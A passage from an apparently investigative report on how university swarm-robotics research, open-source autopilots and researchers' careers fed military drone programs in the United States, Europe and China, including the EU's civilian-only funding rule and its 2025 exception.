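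ArduPilot's developers had discussed military uses of their software on their forum, in a thread titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*. One member of the team called such uses regrettable. He wrote that the team had voted to keep the project out of weapons, but could do little beyond refusing to help and not advertising military uses. Another participant had always been uneasy that ArduPilot can drop bags of flour or fruit on a target, since aiming a bomb takes the same calculation. A third approved of people using the software to defend civilians.

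Both autopilots ended up in Ukrainian weapons, although one project's founder sells to armed forces through his company, Auterion, and ArduPilot's developers refuse to. The refusal still has some effect, because Auterion's customers get finished kits, upgrades and technical support, while anyone who arms an ArduPilot drone has to do without the developers' help. A license that barred military use would be a stronger step, but the software would no longer count as open source under the usual definition, and an army at war would probably ignore the license.

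### How open should the research be?

The 1985 directive's argument for openness is that American science is strong because ideas move freely, and that this strength contributes to security. The argument from PX4 is more practical. At least two people review every change to its code, and the software goes through about a thousand test flights a month, which Auterion says few companies with closed software can match. Drones that deliver medicine or inspect bridges are safer as a result. Openness can also help the weaker side in a war, as it helped Ukraine.

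The argument for limits is that researchers can't take back what they release or choose who uses it. The United States has warned its partners in the Middle East that Islamic State could use PX4 to equip its drones, according to Swissinfo. Andrew Reddie, who runs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, told the broadcaster that export controls are hard to enforce on software. He also warned that governments may pay for a core technology and later find it in a weapon.

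Before a project starts, ETH asks about military uses, and Carnegie Mellon first asks about publication. The head of a Swiss public program that promotes robotics says it does not support military applications. These checks would have done little to keep PX4 out of military use. Its creators were students trying to win an indoor flying contest, so nobody would have refused them permission, and the code had already spread widely by the time armed forces took an interest.

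A release helps an armed force more when the work would be hard to redo. Researchers reached neighbor averaging by more than one route, so keeping one of the papers secret would have delayed a weapons program very little. A reliable autopilot takes hundreds of people years to build, and a small armed group could not easily reproduce it. The case for limits is therefore stronger for working code than for papers, and strongest for code that matters mainly in combat, such as software that picks out a tank and guides a drone into it. A laboratory could publish the method and withhold that code, much as some AI companies publish research but don't release their models. It would have to recognize the dangerous code and decide to withhold it before the first release.

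## Graduates, founders and program managers

Researchers who leave a laboratory take their knowledge with them, even if the laboratory withholds its code. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't write all of it down, such as a feel for what will break first when flying a swarm. They also remember approaches their colleagues tried and dropped, which journals rarely publish, and know whom to call at a test range or a funding agency. It is therefore reasonable to expect that people carried a good deal of knowledge from universities into military programs, although only a few careers leave enough of a public record to trace.

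### What fifty drones taught the people who flew them

The Naval Postgraduate School's flight of fifty drones on August 27, 2015 shows what this practical knowledge consists of, because the team documented an unusual amount of it. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) devotes more space to getting the planes ready, launched and communicating with one another than to how they coordinated.

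Preparation was the first obstacle. At 20 minutes per plane, checking fifty planes one at a time would take more than 16 hours. The team wrote software that cut each check to under ten minutes and ran three stations at once, but still set aside nearly four hours. It had also learned to prepare four planes for every three it wanted in the air. For the record flight it prepared 68 and launched 51, one more than planned, because one plane had a problem and someone had to take it out of the group and land it by hand.

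The batteries lasted about 50 minutes. A plane took off every 33.5 seconds on average, so the launch took 28 minutes. The first plane had used more than half its battery before the last one took off. All fifty were in the air together for 9 minutes and 45 seconds.

A simulation could easily miss how the radios behaved. Every plane broadcast its position over wifi ten times a second. Planes on the ground received one another's messages well, as did planes in the air, but once 25 were flying, almost nothing got through between the ground and the air. A method for coordinating takeoffs that relied on those messages would have failed. When all fifty were flying, they circled in two separate areas with weak links between them.

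With ordinary controls, operators were overloaded beyond five or six drones. Dividing the planes among operators would have required a bigger crew for every bigger swarm, so the team divided the work by function. One person monitored the health of all fifty planes and another gave commands to groups of them. Chung later remembered a single operator, but the paper and the U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) both describe two.

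Very little of this came from swarm theory. Each plane determined on its own which member of its group was flying highest and followed it. Chung and colleagues listed consensus algorithms as future work.

An engineer could learn all this from the paper, which came out in May 2016. But the paper gives only the ratio of four to three and leaves out how a technician can tell that a plane is about to cause trouble. Its lead author had joined DARPA three months before it came out.

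### From the Navy's university to DARPA

Timothy Chung got into robotics as an undergraduate at Cornell, where he worked on teams of soccer-playing robots. He then earned a doctorate at Caltech, finishing in 2007. One of his two advisers was the consensus theorist Richard Murray, and Caltech was then part of the Air Force's project on cooperating vehicles. In ENGenuity's *Alumnus Profile*, an interview for Caltech engineering alumni, Chung talks about Murray's teaching but not about that project, so it is unclear whether it helped fund his studies.

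He became an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, where a mentor, a retired Navy captain, asked him about the robot soccer and saw a connection to a military problem. Their conversations, which citations would not record, led to research on large teams of robots that defend against other large teams.

Chung's group expanded its swarm from 20 planes in May 2015 to 30 in July and 50 in August, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. Chung told ENGenuity that there had been many doubters and that even DARPA thought he was moving too fast. DARPA hired him as a program manager in February 2016, according to *Dr. Timothy Chung*, a biography from DSIAC, a Pentagon information center. At DARPA he ran OFFSET and the cadets' swarm contest.

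A DARPA program manager writes the call for proposals, chooses among the applicants and decides what each field test will demand. Chung came to the job with contacts and a fairly exact idea of what one or two people could control. His old laboratory helped run the cadets' contest. In November 2016 it tested a ten-against-ten battle with rules like those of capture the flag, in which planes "tagged" opponents in the air and tried to land near the other team's flag, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *ARSENL Team Advances Team vs. Team Swarm Research*. The cadets fought with 25 planes on each side the following April. The work may have gone to his former colleagues simply because hardly anyone else had flown so many planes at once.

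At OFFSET's last experiment, Northrop Grumman's crew also split the work between one person who gave orders and another who watched the robots' health. The company's engineers traced OFFSET back to the fifty-drone work, so the two arrangements are connected.

Chung's case is an imperfect example of transfer from universities, though, because his move to DARPA took him from one part of the Defense Department to another. The Naval Postgraduate School belongs to the Navy, and he was already deputy director of a robotics consortium that the Secretary of the Navy had set up. He had left civilian academia earlier, when he took a teaching job at the school after graduating from Caltech.

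Program managers also leave for industry. Chung joined Microsoft in March 2022, four months after OFFSET's final experiment, in a division that serves government and commercial customers, according to DARPA's *Dr Timothy Chung*. The companies were still looking for a military buyer when their best-informed advocate in government left. His old office also recruits from industry. One program manager arrived in February 2026 from EpiSci, an autonomy company, and had earlier worked at the Air Force Test Pilot School, according to DARPA's *Chris "Doc" Cotting*.

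### From Carnegie Mellon to Shield AI

Nathan Michael ran a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon that worked on robots for places where satellite navigation fails. He wrote more than 150 papers on single robots and robot teams, and in 2012 he helped develop a two-robot system for the response to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. His sponsors included the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force, DARPA, the Pentagon's threat reduction agency, the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation. *Nathan Michael*, a Shield AI company biography, and *From Lab to Launch*, the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's announcement of a talk he gave there, both list these sponsors.

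Shield AI makes drones and AI pilot software for armed forces. Michael became its chief technology officer in July 2018, according to Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors. In an interview that Shield AI (2019) published the following June, the interviewer still addressed him as director of his Carnegie Mellon laboratory, which had public sponsors. He therefore held both positions for at least eleven months.

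Michael's expertise closely fits the company's first product, Nova, a quadcopter that flies ahead of soldiers to help clear buildings, where walls block satellite signals and radio links drop out. But he can't have been the main reason Nova worked. The company was founded in 2015, and special operations forces have used Nova in combat since 2018, the year he arrived, according to Janes. He may well have shaped what the company built afterward. Nova was not a swarm, and the knowledge he brought was most plausibly about how a single drone finds its way alone, which every drone in a swarm would also need.

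Michael's earlier work is published and publicly available, but when he returned to Carnegie Mellon for the talk *From Lab to Launch*, the institute banned photographs and recordings and offered no video link.

### How a grant becomes a company

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 is one of two laws that make it fairly easy to start a company from a publicly funded laboratory. It lets a university own the inventions that its researchers make with federal money. Before that, the government usually kept the rights, and many inventions sat unused. The university can patent an invention and license it to a company, including one that the inventor has founded, and it must share the royalties with the inventor. The government keeps a free license to use the invention or have a contractor use it on its behalf, so the university can't use its patent to stop the Pentagon from using the invention. The act matters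 little for a published rule such as neighbor averaging, which anybody can program.

The second law created the Small Business Innovation Research program in 1982. It requires the Pentagon and other agencies with large research budgets to reserve a share of that money for small companies. A small first award pays for a feasibility study, and a larger second award pays for a prototype. If the prototype works, an agency can buy the product without holding another competition. A related program funds small companies that work with a university or another nonprofit laboratory. The awards are contracts and grants rather than investments, so founders keep all their shares. The Pentagon can also become a company's first customer.

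The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Laboratory lists 13 start-ups, according to *In the GRASP of Death* (2026), an investigation by Penn's student magazine, *34th Street*. Penn often licenses technology to a new company and takes shares in it, so the university gains if the company does well, whoever its customers are. The three best-documented companies ended up in quite different businesses.

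Daniel Mellinger co-founded KMel Robotics, which made the quadrotors for Penn's TerraSwarm work. The chip company Qualcomm bought KMel, and Mellinger spoke about Qualcomm's work on automated driving at a Philadelphia robotics event, according to Penn Today's *For Philly Tech Week, a showcase for cutting-edge robots*. In this case, knowledge from a laboratory with military sponsors went to a civilian industry.

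Nader Elm and Vijay Kumar founded Exyn. Kumar has received $5.5 million from the Pentagon in a 2015 grant and another $2 million since 2017 for research on drones that navigate by themselves. The company left Penn in 2014, according to Technical.ly's *Lessons from a drone startup's pivot from research to commercialization*, and sells drones that map mines and the insides of buildings. Exyn used to promise on its website that it would not support the weaponization of its systems. In 2025 it set up a subsidiary, Range, which describes itself on its website as "focused exclusively on defense." By late March 2026 the page with Exyn's promise was gone. Ben Williams, Exyn's chief operating officer, told 34th Street Magazine that the policy hadn't changed in practice and that the company wasn't pursuing weapons. Penn and Kumar still own shares in Exyn.

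Avik De and Gavin Kenneally, who met as doctoral students at Penn, founded Ghost Robotics, and its first contract was with the Naval Special Warfare Command. The company's four-legged robots build on technology from the laboratory of Daniel Koditschek, who estimates that about 85 percent of his research support over his career has come from the Pentagon. The connection between public money, university research and a military customer is clearer here than in any of the other careers, but the research concerned legged robots rather than swarms.

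Professors can also bring their expertise to the military through temporary government posts. Michael Horowitz, a Penn professor, served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense in 2023 and 2024. He worked on speeding up the Pentagon's adoption of AI and autonomous systems, then returned to Penn.

### Where everyone else went

Chung, Michael and the Ghost founders are easy to find because they ended up in military work. A researcher who works backward from military programs will miss the graduates who went into other fields, such as banking. Judging how common such moves are requires starting from a laboratory and counting everyone who passed through it.

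The Stanford Multi-Robot Systems Lab works in the relevant field, and its *Principal Investigator* page lists 37 former members, nearly all with an employer or a university, so readers can trace where they went.

| Where the 37 are | Number |
|---|---|
| Universities | 12 |
| Car makers and self-driving companies | 8 |
| Large technology companies | 6 |
| Robotics companies and institutes | 4 |
| Military laboratories and arms makers | 3 |
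| Elsewhere | 3 |
| No employer listed | 1 |

The three in military work are at the Army Research Laboratory, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and MBDA, a European missile maker. That is about one in twelve, while more than one in five work at companies that make cars or self-driving software.

Penn's recent graduates followed a similar pattern. GRASP Lab (2026) lists the next employers of 14 doctoral students and postdocs who left in the 2025–26 academic year. Five went to universities and three to the self-driving companies Zoox and Waymo. One joined Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary that does military work. Victoria Edwards, whose thesis on dividing tasks among many robots was close to swarm robotics, took a teaching post at the College of the Atlantic in Maine. An earlier graduate, Ali Ahmadzadeh, became a strategist at the hedge fund Citadel, according to the GRASP Lab directory.

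Master's graduates seem somewhat more likely than doctoral graduates to go straight to defense employers. Penn's directory lists one at a Navy weapons center and another at Palantir, a data company with large military contracts. An undated list for a robotics master's program, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Career Placement*, has three graduates at Lockheed Martin and eight at Apple. Part of the difference is probably that many doctoral students are foreign and often can't get the security clearance that defense jobs require.

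These lists understate the military connection. Each one gives a single job per person, so a graduate who spent five years at a defense contractor before joining Waymo counts as a Waymo employee. Some of the technology companies also sell to armed forces. The lists miss the most military work among professors. Koditschek told 34th Street Magazine that very few robotics faculty lack a close association with the Pentagon. Penn's directory lists Julie Adams as a 1995 PhD and a professor at Oregon State, but doesn't mention her years of work on OFFSET with Raytheon BBN. If the Stanford alumni who became professors follow the same path, many of them will do military research without leaving a university.

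Even if only a small share of researchers moved into military drone programs, they could have had a large effect. OFFSET had one program manager at a time, and Shield AI has one chief technology officer, so who moved and into what position matters more than how many moved.

Counting how many companies that sell drones to the military have founders who trained in university laboratories would show how much those companies depend on the laboratories. The entrants in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, a $1.1 billion program to buy small drones from American firms, are a natural group to count. In June 2026, 49 companies took part in a 12-day trial in Michigan, and 19 went through to the next round. *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon's drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) reports that 15 of the 19 were no more than 13 years old, and that eight of those had existed for less than about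 four. It doesn't trace where most of the founders trained. The one origin it describes in detail is that of Ascent AeroSystems, which two brothers and a friend started in 2014 because they wanted a drone tough enough to carry in a backpack on hiking and climbing trips.

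## Swarm research under European and Chinese funding rules

American swarm researchers could take money from the Army and the National Science Foundation in the same year, and the fundamental research exclusion let them publish work funded by either. The European Union kept its main research program entirely civilian until 2026 and paid for military research from other budgets. China's government has a policy of integrating military and civilian research. If funding rules decide where research ends up, swarm robotics should have entered military use differently in each place.

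### The civilian-only rule

The EU funds research through large seven-year programs. Universities, companies and public laboratories usually apply in cross-border groups. Horizon 2020 ran from 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe runs until the end of 2027. Research under Horizon Europe must have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and Horizon 2020 had the same rule. The European Parliament and Council of the EU created the first exception to this rule in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025), which contains the quoted wording.

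The rule concerns a project's intended use. It doesn't exclude arms companies or stop anyone from later using the published results in a weapon. Police work and border security count as civilian. Applicants could therefore satisfy the rule with a sincere civilian purpose even when an army would want the same robots.

*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen 2019), a paper for a network of European arms control institutes, traced European funding for military research. Member states have jointly funded defense research through the European Defence Agency since 2005. The EU itself began paying in 2015, first for a small pilot project and then for a €90 million program that ran from 2017 to 2020. The European Defence Fund took over in 2021. The European Parliament made sure that the fund could not pay for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention,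 but it gave up most other scrutiny of the spending.

Legally the European Defence Fund belongs to Horizon Europe, so the wall between civilian and military research runs through a single program.

### Who worked on both sides of the wall

Verbruggen's *Supplementary documentation to European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Paper no. 65* lists 17 swarm projects with a military or security purpose that the EU funded or coordinated. She warned that the list was neither complete nor representative, and that it was often hard to tell a swarm from any other multi-robot system. The projects had two types of funder, and universities took part in projects paid for by each.

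| Source of the money | Projects | With named participants | With a university among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian research programs | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| European Defence Agency | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| EU defense research budgets | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defense pact among member states (PESCO) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some institutions worked under both defense and civilian funding. From 2007 to 2010, the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa and the Polytechnic University of Madrid worked with the German missile maker Diehl BGT Defence on a European Defence Agency project that simulated a team of coordinating robots. Both universities later joined a civilian-funded swarm project under Horizon 2020. The defense company Thales and the French naval robot maker ECA Robotics also had partners under both kinds of funding.

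The Horizon 2020 project SWARMs, which ran from 2015 to 2018, brought together 29 participants who wanted groups of underwater robots to cooperate. It was unrelated to Penn's SWARMS grant. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so such robots have to exchange messages by sound, which is slow and carries little data. This problem affects both pipeline inspection and naval mine hunting.

Verbruggen judged SWARMs to be mostly civilian. But several defense companies took part, and she found that the project had produced papers on intrusions into military networks, underwater communication for military systems and ways to avoid detection by an adversary. In one of these papers, two researchers modeled surveillance as a game in which one player places sensors around an area and the other looks for the path in and out with the smallest chance of being seen. The result could help a port authority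 place its sensors well or a submarine commander get past them.

ROBORDER, which Horizon 2020 funded from 2017 to 2021, is a harder case for the rule. It aimed to develop an autonomous swarm of different kinds of robots that would watch borders and detect pollution at sea as well as crime. The participants included police forces from several countries, the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens, Sheffield Hallam University, the Greek defense ministry and a NATO research center. A swarm that can find people crossing a field at night can do much of an infantry scout's job, but the project counted as civilian because its users would be border guards.

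According to Verbruggen, the participants mostly published on communications, and one paper tested augmented and virtual reality for directing a swarm. In the project's leaked internal ethics review, the reviewers considered and dismissed the risk that the technology would spread to others. They did not discuss the implications of EU governments using the swarm themselves.

### EuroSWARM and its critics

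EuroSWARM was an openly military project, one of three that the EU chose for its 2015 defense pilot. It brought together Cranfield University in Britain, the University of Patras in Greece, and the French and Swedish defense research laboratories. The team built an unarmed swarm of drones, remote-controlled cars and fixed sensors, and used it in the demonstration to examine a suspicious-looking vehicle. Hyo-sang Shin, the project's lead researcher at Cranfield, told Inside Higher Ed, an American news site, that such a swarm could scout an area before troops went in.

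Critics objected mainly to the direction of the work. Bram Vranken of the Belgian peace group Vredesactie conceded that the EU had not yet paid for killer robots in the strict sense, but thought it favored systems that pushed toward autonomy. Vredesactie belonged to the Researchers for Peace campaign, which collected signatures from more than 600 researchers opposing further military use of the EU research budget. Stuart Parkinson, who directs the British group Scientists for Global Responsibility and had left electrical engineering because military funders dominated it, was more cautious about judging single projects. He thought automating a drone's landing was much less troubling than automating the decision to fire. Many projects fall somewhere between, he thought, and in doubtful cases he advised looking at who was funding the work.

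Shin accepted that EuroSWARM might one day be used in a lethal autonomous weapon, but said that "any technology can be dangerous." He would "probably" agree to work on weapons if the work might protect soldiers or civilians, and he opposed letting drones fire without a human decision. He expected regulation to do more good than academic boycotts such as the one proposed against the South Korean university KAIST.

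He turned out to be partly right, since the European Defence Fund is not allowed to pay for lethal autonomous weapons. But that restriction applies only to the fund's own budget, and a company or defense ministry that reads the EuroSWARM papers can build whatever its own government allows.

Parkinson's test of looking at the funder also works poorly for EuroSWARM, which had a defense budget. One of the papers that Verbruggen lists under the project describes software that monitors how something moves and flags suspicious behavior. Shin and his co-authors published it in a journal on intelligent transportation systems. The civilian budget behind SWARMs, meanwhile, paid for papers about military networks.

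### The missing research on control

Verbruggen thought EU swarm projects paid too little attention to whether a person can control the swarm. The European Defence Agency's ASIMUT project studied how to reduce the workload of people who supervise surveillance drones, but she found little about human control in EuroSWARM. Its papers dealt with detecting unusual behavior, dividing up tasks and deciding how often sensors should communicate.

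Her argument rests on the engineering literature. To command a swarm well, an operator needs to know its state and predict how it will respond, and in experiments people do both poorly. When robots reach agreement by exchanging messages, the operator can't see how close they are to agreeing, so any further command may come at a bad moment.

Swarms are also difficult to test. Engineers can check that each robot's program meets its specification, but this doesn't verify the swarm as a whole. Mathematical proofs about a whole swarm often don't hold in practice because messages arrive out of step, or because designers add randomness to keep the robots from doing the same thing at once. The number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of robots that engineers struggle to reproduce errors.

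Some of this applies to the American programs too. The Perdix drones followed "plays" that operators could choose but not change. Verbruggen objected to such playbooks because they contain the designers' intentions rather than the commander's. She wanted project managers to raise these problems early, because a defense project rarely changes course once people have invested money and reputations in it.

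She also wrote that swarm robotics and military swarm work had little contact, even though the two fields were closely related. Her forecast that operational military swarms were a few decades away was too cautious, since Auterion was selling swarm software for attack drones six years later.

### Britain, Germany and Hungary

National governments can set their own rules. Britain's defense ministry ran a swarm project called Many Drones Make Light Work, which Verbruggen dates from 2016 to 2021 and describes as an evaluation of what drone swarms are good for. In March 2019 the ministry awarded £2.5 million to a group that included Durham University and was led by a small company, Blue Bear Systems Research. The project ended in early 2021 with trials of twenty fixed-wing drones over a military range in Cumbria. Blue Bear also took part in Ocean2020, the EU's €35 million naval drone project,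 and the Swedish arms maker Saab bought the company in 2023.

Like the academic sprinters in OFFSET, DARPA's program for urban swarms, the university supplied part of a system that a company ran. Europe's civilian-only rule did not apply because the money did not come from an EU research program.

Some German universities went further than the EU by adopting civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and around seventy universities and colleges followed. The clauses differ widely in strength, and few include any means of enforcement. Bavaria banned them in 2024, arguing that universities should be free to work with the German armed forces.

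The clauses may have affected which German institutions appear on Verbruggen's list. German universities appear in only one of the EU projects, the civilian-funded underwater robot project MORPH. The Fraunhofer Society, a German network of applied research institutes with no such clause, appears in five, including Ocean2020. But Germany would probably have sent much of its defense work to Fraunhofer anyway, since the network exists to do applied research for clients. A clause that restricts only the purpose of research can also leave universities free to work with weapons makers. The German universities' partners in MORPH included Atlas Elektronik, which builds naval weapons.

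Tamás Vicsek's group at Eötvös University in Budapest created Europe's best-known outdoor drone flock. Vicsek is the physicist whose simulation of neighbor averaging inspired control theorists, and in 2014 his group applied the idea to a flock of ten drones. The European Research Council, which funds basic science from the EU's civilian program, had paid for much of the group's work.

In *Optimized Flocking of Autonomous Drones in Confined Environments* (2018), Gábor Vásárhelyi, Vicsek and colleagues flew thirty drones between virtual walls and obstacles with no central controller. Obvious flocking rules work badly at speed because real drones can't brake instantly and their information about one another is always slightly old. The researchers let each drone's velocity differ from its neighbor's only if the two still had room to brake. The resulting model had eleven settings, too many to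 choose sensibly by hand. The team used an evolutionary algorithm to test many combinations in simulation, keep the best and vary them, then flew the winning settings outdoors.

The acknowledgments of the 2018 paper list a grant from the US Air Force. An EU country's leading swarm laboratory had thus moved from European civilian funding to American military funding, while studying the same question and still publishing its results. The EU's rule applied only to EU money. The group's company, CollMot Robotics, has mostly done civilian work, such as drone light shows and crop spraying. The Air Force paid for published research on flocking, and there is no public sign that it got anything more.

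### The rule gives way

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the politics of the civilian-only rule, and in December 2025 the European Parliament approved the first exception to it by 519 votes to 119, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus’ of legislative amendments* (2025). EU lawmakers argued in the regulation that small defense companies have more trouble raising money than others, and that existing programs, including the European Defence Fund, were too slow and too small to help.

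The exception covers the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups and small companies. Its ordinary support may now go to technology with potential military uses if the project also advances a civilian use. Its scheme for larger investments may support purely defense technology, and companies in Ukraine can apply for those defense investments. The rest of Horizon Europe keeps its civilian focus.

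The European Innovation Council opened to dual-use and defense applicants in June 2026, a first for any Horizon Europe scheme, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*. Companies with dual-use products can get grants of up to €2.5 million. A new call offers €100 million in investments for defense companies alone and covers drones and counter-drone systems, among other subjects, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). No EU program had bought shares directly in defense companies before. The funding guide *Dual use and defence technologies* explains that applicants for dual-use support must show credible civilian and military markets, while defense companies need no civilian customers.

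University laboratories can't apply for this EU money because the recipient has to be a company, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU left in place a provision that lets individuals apply if they intend to found one. A professor who has developed a swarm algorithm on a civilian grant could therefore seek EU money to turn it into a product with military customers. Ghost Robotics and Exyn came out of Penn's laboratories in roughly this way. American founders have had public grants for military products since the 1980s, and the EU's rules for turning research into a business are now closer to the American ones.

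Another program, AGILE, will spend €115 million on small companies with new defense products. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) announced the program's final adoption on October 12, 2026. Part of the money is for adapting civilian technology to military use, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). This is the kind of work Lincoln Laboratory did when it turned the MIT students' folding drone into Perdix.

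The next Horizon Europe, for 2028 to 2034, may go much further. In June 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make "dual-use by design" a general principle of the program, according to the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). They would also let the EIC keep funding defense technology, up to a fixed share of its budget.

The European University Association, which has more than 900 members and affiliates, strongly opposed defense-only projects in the EIC, even with a capped budget, calling them a significant departure from the program's civilian focus. EUA (2026) argued that allowing dual-use work throughout the program would put its civilian character at risk. The association preferred separate, clearly labeled calls with strong safeguards, particularly to protect basic science.

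The argument for labeling projects as civilian or military is practical. Under the old rule, a student who joined a Horizon project at least knew what the sponsor wanted it for. If any project may have a military purpose, students have to find out each time, as those on American grants already do. The arguments against labels are that they were already misleading in projects such as ROBORDER, and that a program with an openly military interest can also require a proper ethics review of military use.

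The Horizon plan is not yet final. The Parliament's research committee adopted its position on November 10, 2026, asking for €200 billion instead of the proposed €175 billion. The Brussels Times reported in *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) that the full Parliament still had to vote and that negotiations with the member states were still to come.

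### Military-civil fusion

For decades, Chinese leaders have wanted civilian industry and the military to share technology. Under Xi Jinping the policy took the name military-civil fusion. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has chaired the high-level commission that directs it. The policy is meant to get universities, private companies, state arms makers and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to share research, facilities and trained people.

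In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai described an ambitious policy with uneven results. Chinese planners, they wrote, had partly modeled it on the close ties between American universities, companies and the Pentagon. Their report for CNAS, the think tank that published Scharre's work on swarms, disputed American officials' frequent portrayal of the policy as giving the PLA whatever any Chinese laboratory invents. China would have had less need of such a policy if its universities and army had already worked together smoothly.

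Chinese universities differ greatly in how close they are to the military. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha belongs to the PLA. Seven others, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, answer to the industry ministry and have worked for arms makers since the early decades of the People's Republic. They include Beihang University in Beijing, which specializes in aerospace. Most leading universities, including Zhejiang University, answer to the education ministry, though many have agreements with the state agency for the defense industry. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank with funding from Australia's defense department, lists such an agreement for Zhejiang in its *China Defence Universities Tracker*.

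### From Philadelphia to a bamboo forest

The most widely admired Chinese swarm came from civilian research with partly American roots. Shaojie Shen earned his doctorate at Penn in 2014 under Vijay Kumar, in the laboratory that had run the Army's SWARMS project. There he worked with Nathan Michael, later of Carnegie Mellon and Shield AI, on drones that navigate indoors without satellite signals. Shen then moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where he taught Fei Gao, who finished his doctorate in 2019 and then started his own group at Zhejiang University.

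In *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild* (2022), Xin Zhou, Gao and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a dense bamboo forest. Each drone works out its own position from a camera and motion sensors and maps nearby obstacles. It then plans a path for the next few seconds and sends it to the others by radio. Each drone treats the paths it receives as moving obstacles and adjusts its own.

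Two features made this practical on a tiny computer. The planner checks for obstacles only where its current path would hit one, instead of calculating the distance to everything around it. It also adjusts the timing of a path as well as its shape, so two drones can use the same gap between the trees one after the other. Planning takes a few thousandths of a second. The drones fly without a leader, satellite navigation or outside cameras to track them.

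The researchers suggested uses such as disaster relief and wildlife surveys. They also had several drones follow a moving person from different angles, so when a tree blocked one drone's view, the others could still see the person. This ability would be useful to film crews and to soldiers hunting someone in a forest.

The group has released much of its planning code under the same license as ArduPilot, and laboratories in the United States can download it as easily as those in China. The license lets an army that modifies the code for its own drones keep its changes secret, as long as it doesn't give the modified code to anyone else.

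There appears to be no public evidence that the PLA or a Chinese arms maker has used the Zhejiang planner. The policy of military-civil fusion and the university's agreement with the defense agency make such use more plausible, but they don't show that it happened. Michael, who stayed in the United States, has the clearest documented move into military work of anyone in this line of research.

### The defense universities

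The military purpose of swarm research at Beihang is documented. Haibin Duan's group there has published for years on methods modeled on animals. One of them, pigeon-inspired optimization, imitates homing pigeons, which are thought to steer first by the sun and the Earth's magnetic field and then by landmarks. Each "pigeon" is a candidate solution, such as a possible route for a drone. The method can plan the path of a single aircraft, so research that uses it doesn't necessarily involve a drone swarm.

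Other Beihang work concerns combat between groups of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that engineers there had modeled defending drones on hawks, which pick out the most vulnerable prey, and attacking drones on doves. In a simulated five-on-five battle without radio jamming, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. Reuters reported in October 2025 on a Beihang patent filing in which the language model DeepSeek helps a drone swarm decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets, mainly other drones. The filing shows that researchers worked on a military problem and thought their solution worth protecting, but not that anyone built the system.

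The large Chinese swarm flights have come from state companies and the PLA's university. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 67 fixed-wing drones together in 2016 and 119 in June 2017, sixteen more than the Pentagon had released over China Lake eight months earlier. In 2020 it showed a truck with 48 launch tubes for small attack drones. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could direct more than 200 drones. OFFSET's best run in 2021 involved fewer. In the Chinese report, a researcher from the National University of Defense Technology said the drones divided tasks among themselves and could keep operating under jamming.

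State television has good reason to flatter the PLA, and it gave no measurements that would let an outsider tell a drone swarm from massed drones. Still, the National University of Defense Technology is the clearest case in any country of a university taking part in a military swarm, because the university is itself part of the PLA. Little technology had to move from one to the other, so the case is poor evidence of how research moves from a civilian campus to an army.

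### What the rules changed

The three systems are not independent, which limits what a comparison can prove. Shen trained at Penn while the Pentagon was paying for much of the laboratory's research, and the US Air Force supported the flocking group in Budapest. The neighbor-averaging rule and the boids model were available to everyone. Some of the same people did swarm research in both Philadelphia and Hangzhou, which is one reason for any resemblance between the work in the two cities.

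The EU's entire defense research program for 2017 to 2020 was worth €90 million, while the US Army's DCIST award to Penn and its partners alone was worth $27 million. Europe had no counterpart to OFFSET in those years. If European armies were slower to fly large swarms, small military budgets would explain it at least as well as the civilian-only rule. The evidence from China consists largely of patents, state television and published papers, with few of the grant records that make the American and European projects traceable.

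Within those limits, the civilian-only rule seems to have changed what applicants promised more than what they could do. Thales still took part in SWARMs and a defense ministry in ROBORDER, and EU universities could still take defense money elsewhere. But Horizon applicants had to design for a civilian user, and a swarm for border guards will have different sensors, test sites and partners from one that has to survive an enemy's jamming. Those differences make up much of what an army would still have to develop.

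The largest difference may be where students go to work. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, nearly 30 percent of the Seven Sons graduates who found jobs in 2018 went into China's defense research sector. Three of the 37 former members of Stanford's multi-robot laboratory were in military work. These groups are very different, since the first includes graduates in every subject and the second comes from a single laboratory. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that long-standing ties between universities and employers move more people into military work than the rules of any one grant do.

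Europe may soon provide a better test, because the European Commission has to monitor and collect data on how the EIC uses its exception to the civilian-only rule. Researchers will then be able to compare university spin-offs founded before June 2026 with later ones in the same countries and program.

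## Researchers who accepted, refused or set conditions

Whatever the funding rules, swarm researchers decide whether to apply for defense money. Some people in and around the field have accepted it, some have accepted it with conditions, and others have refused it or campaigned to change what colleagues and universities do. Several have explained their reasons in public.

### Taking the money

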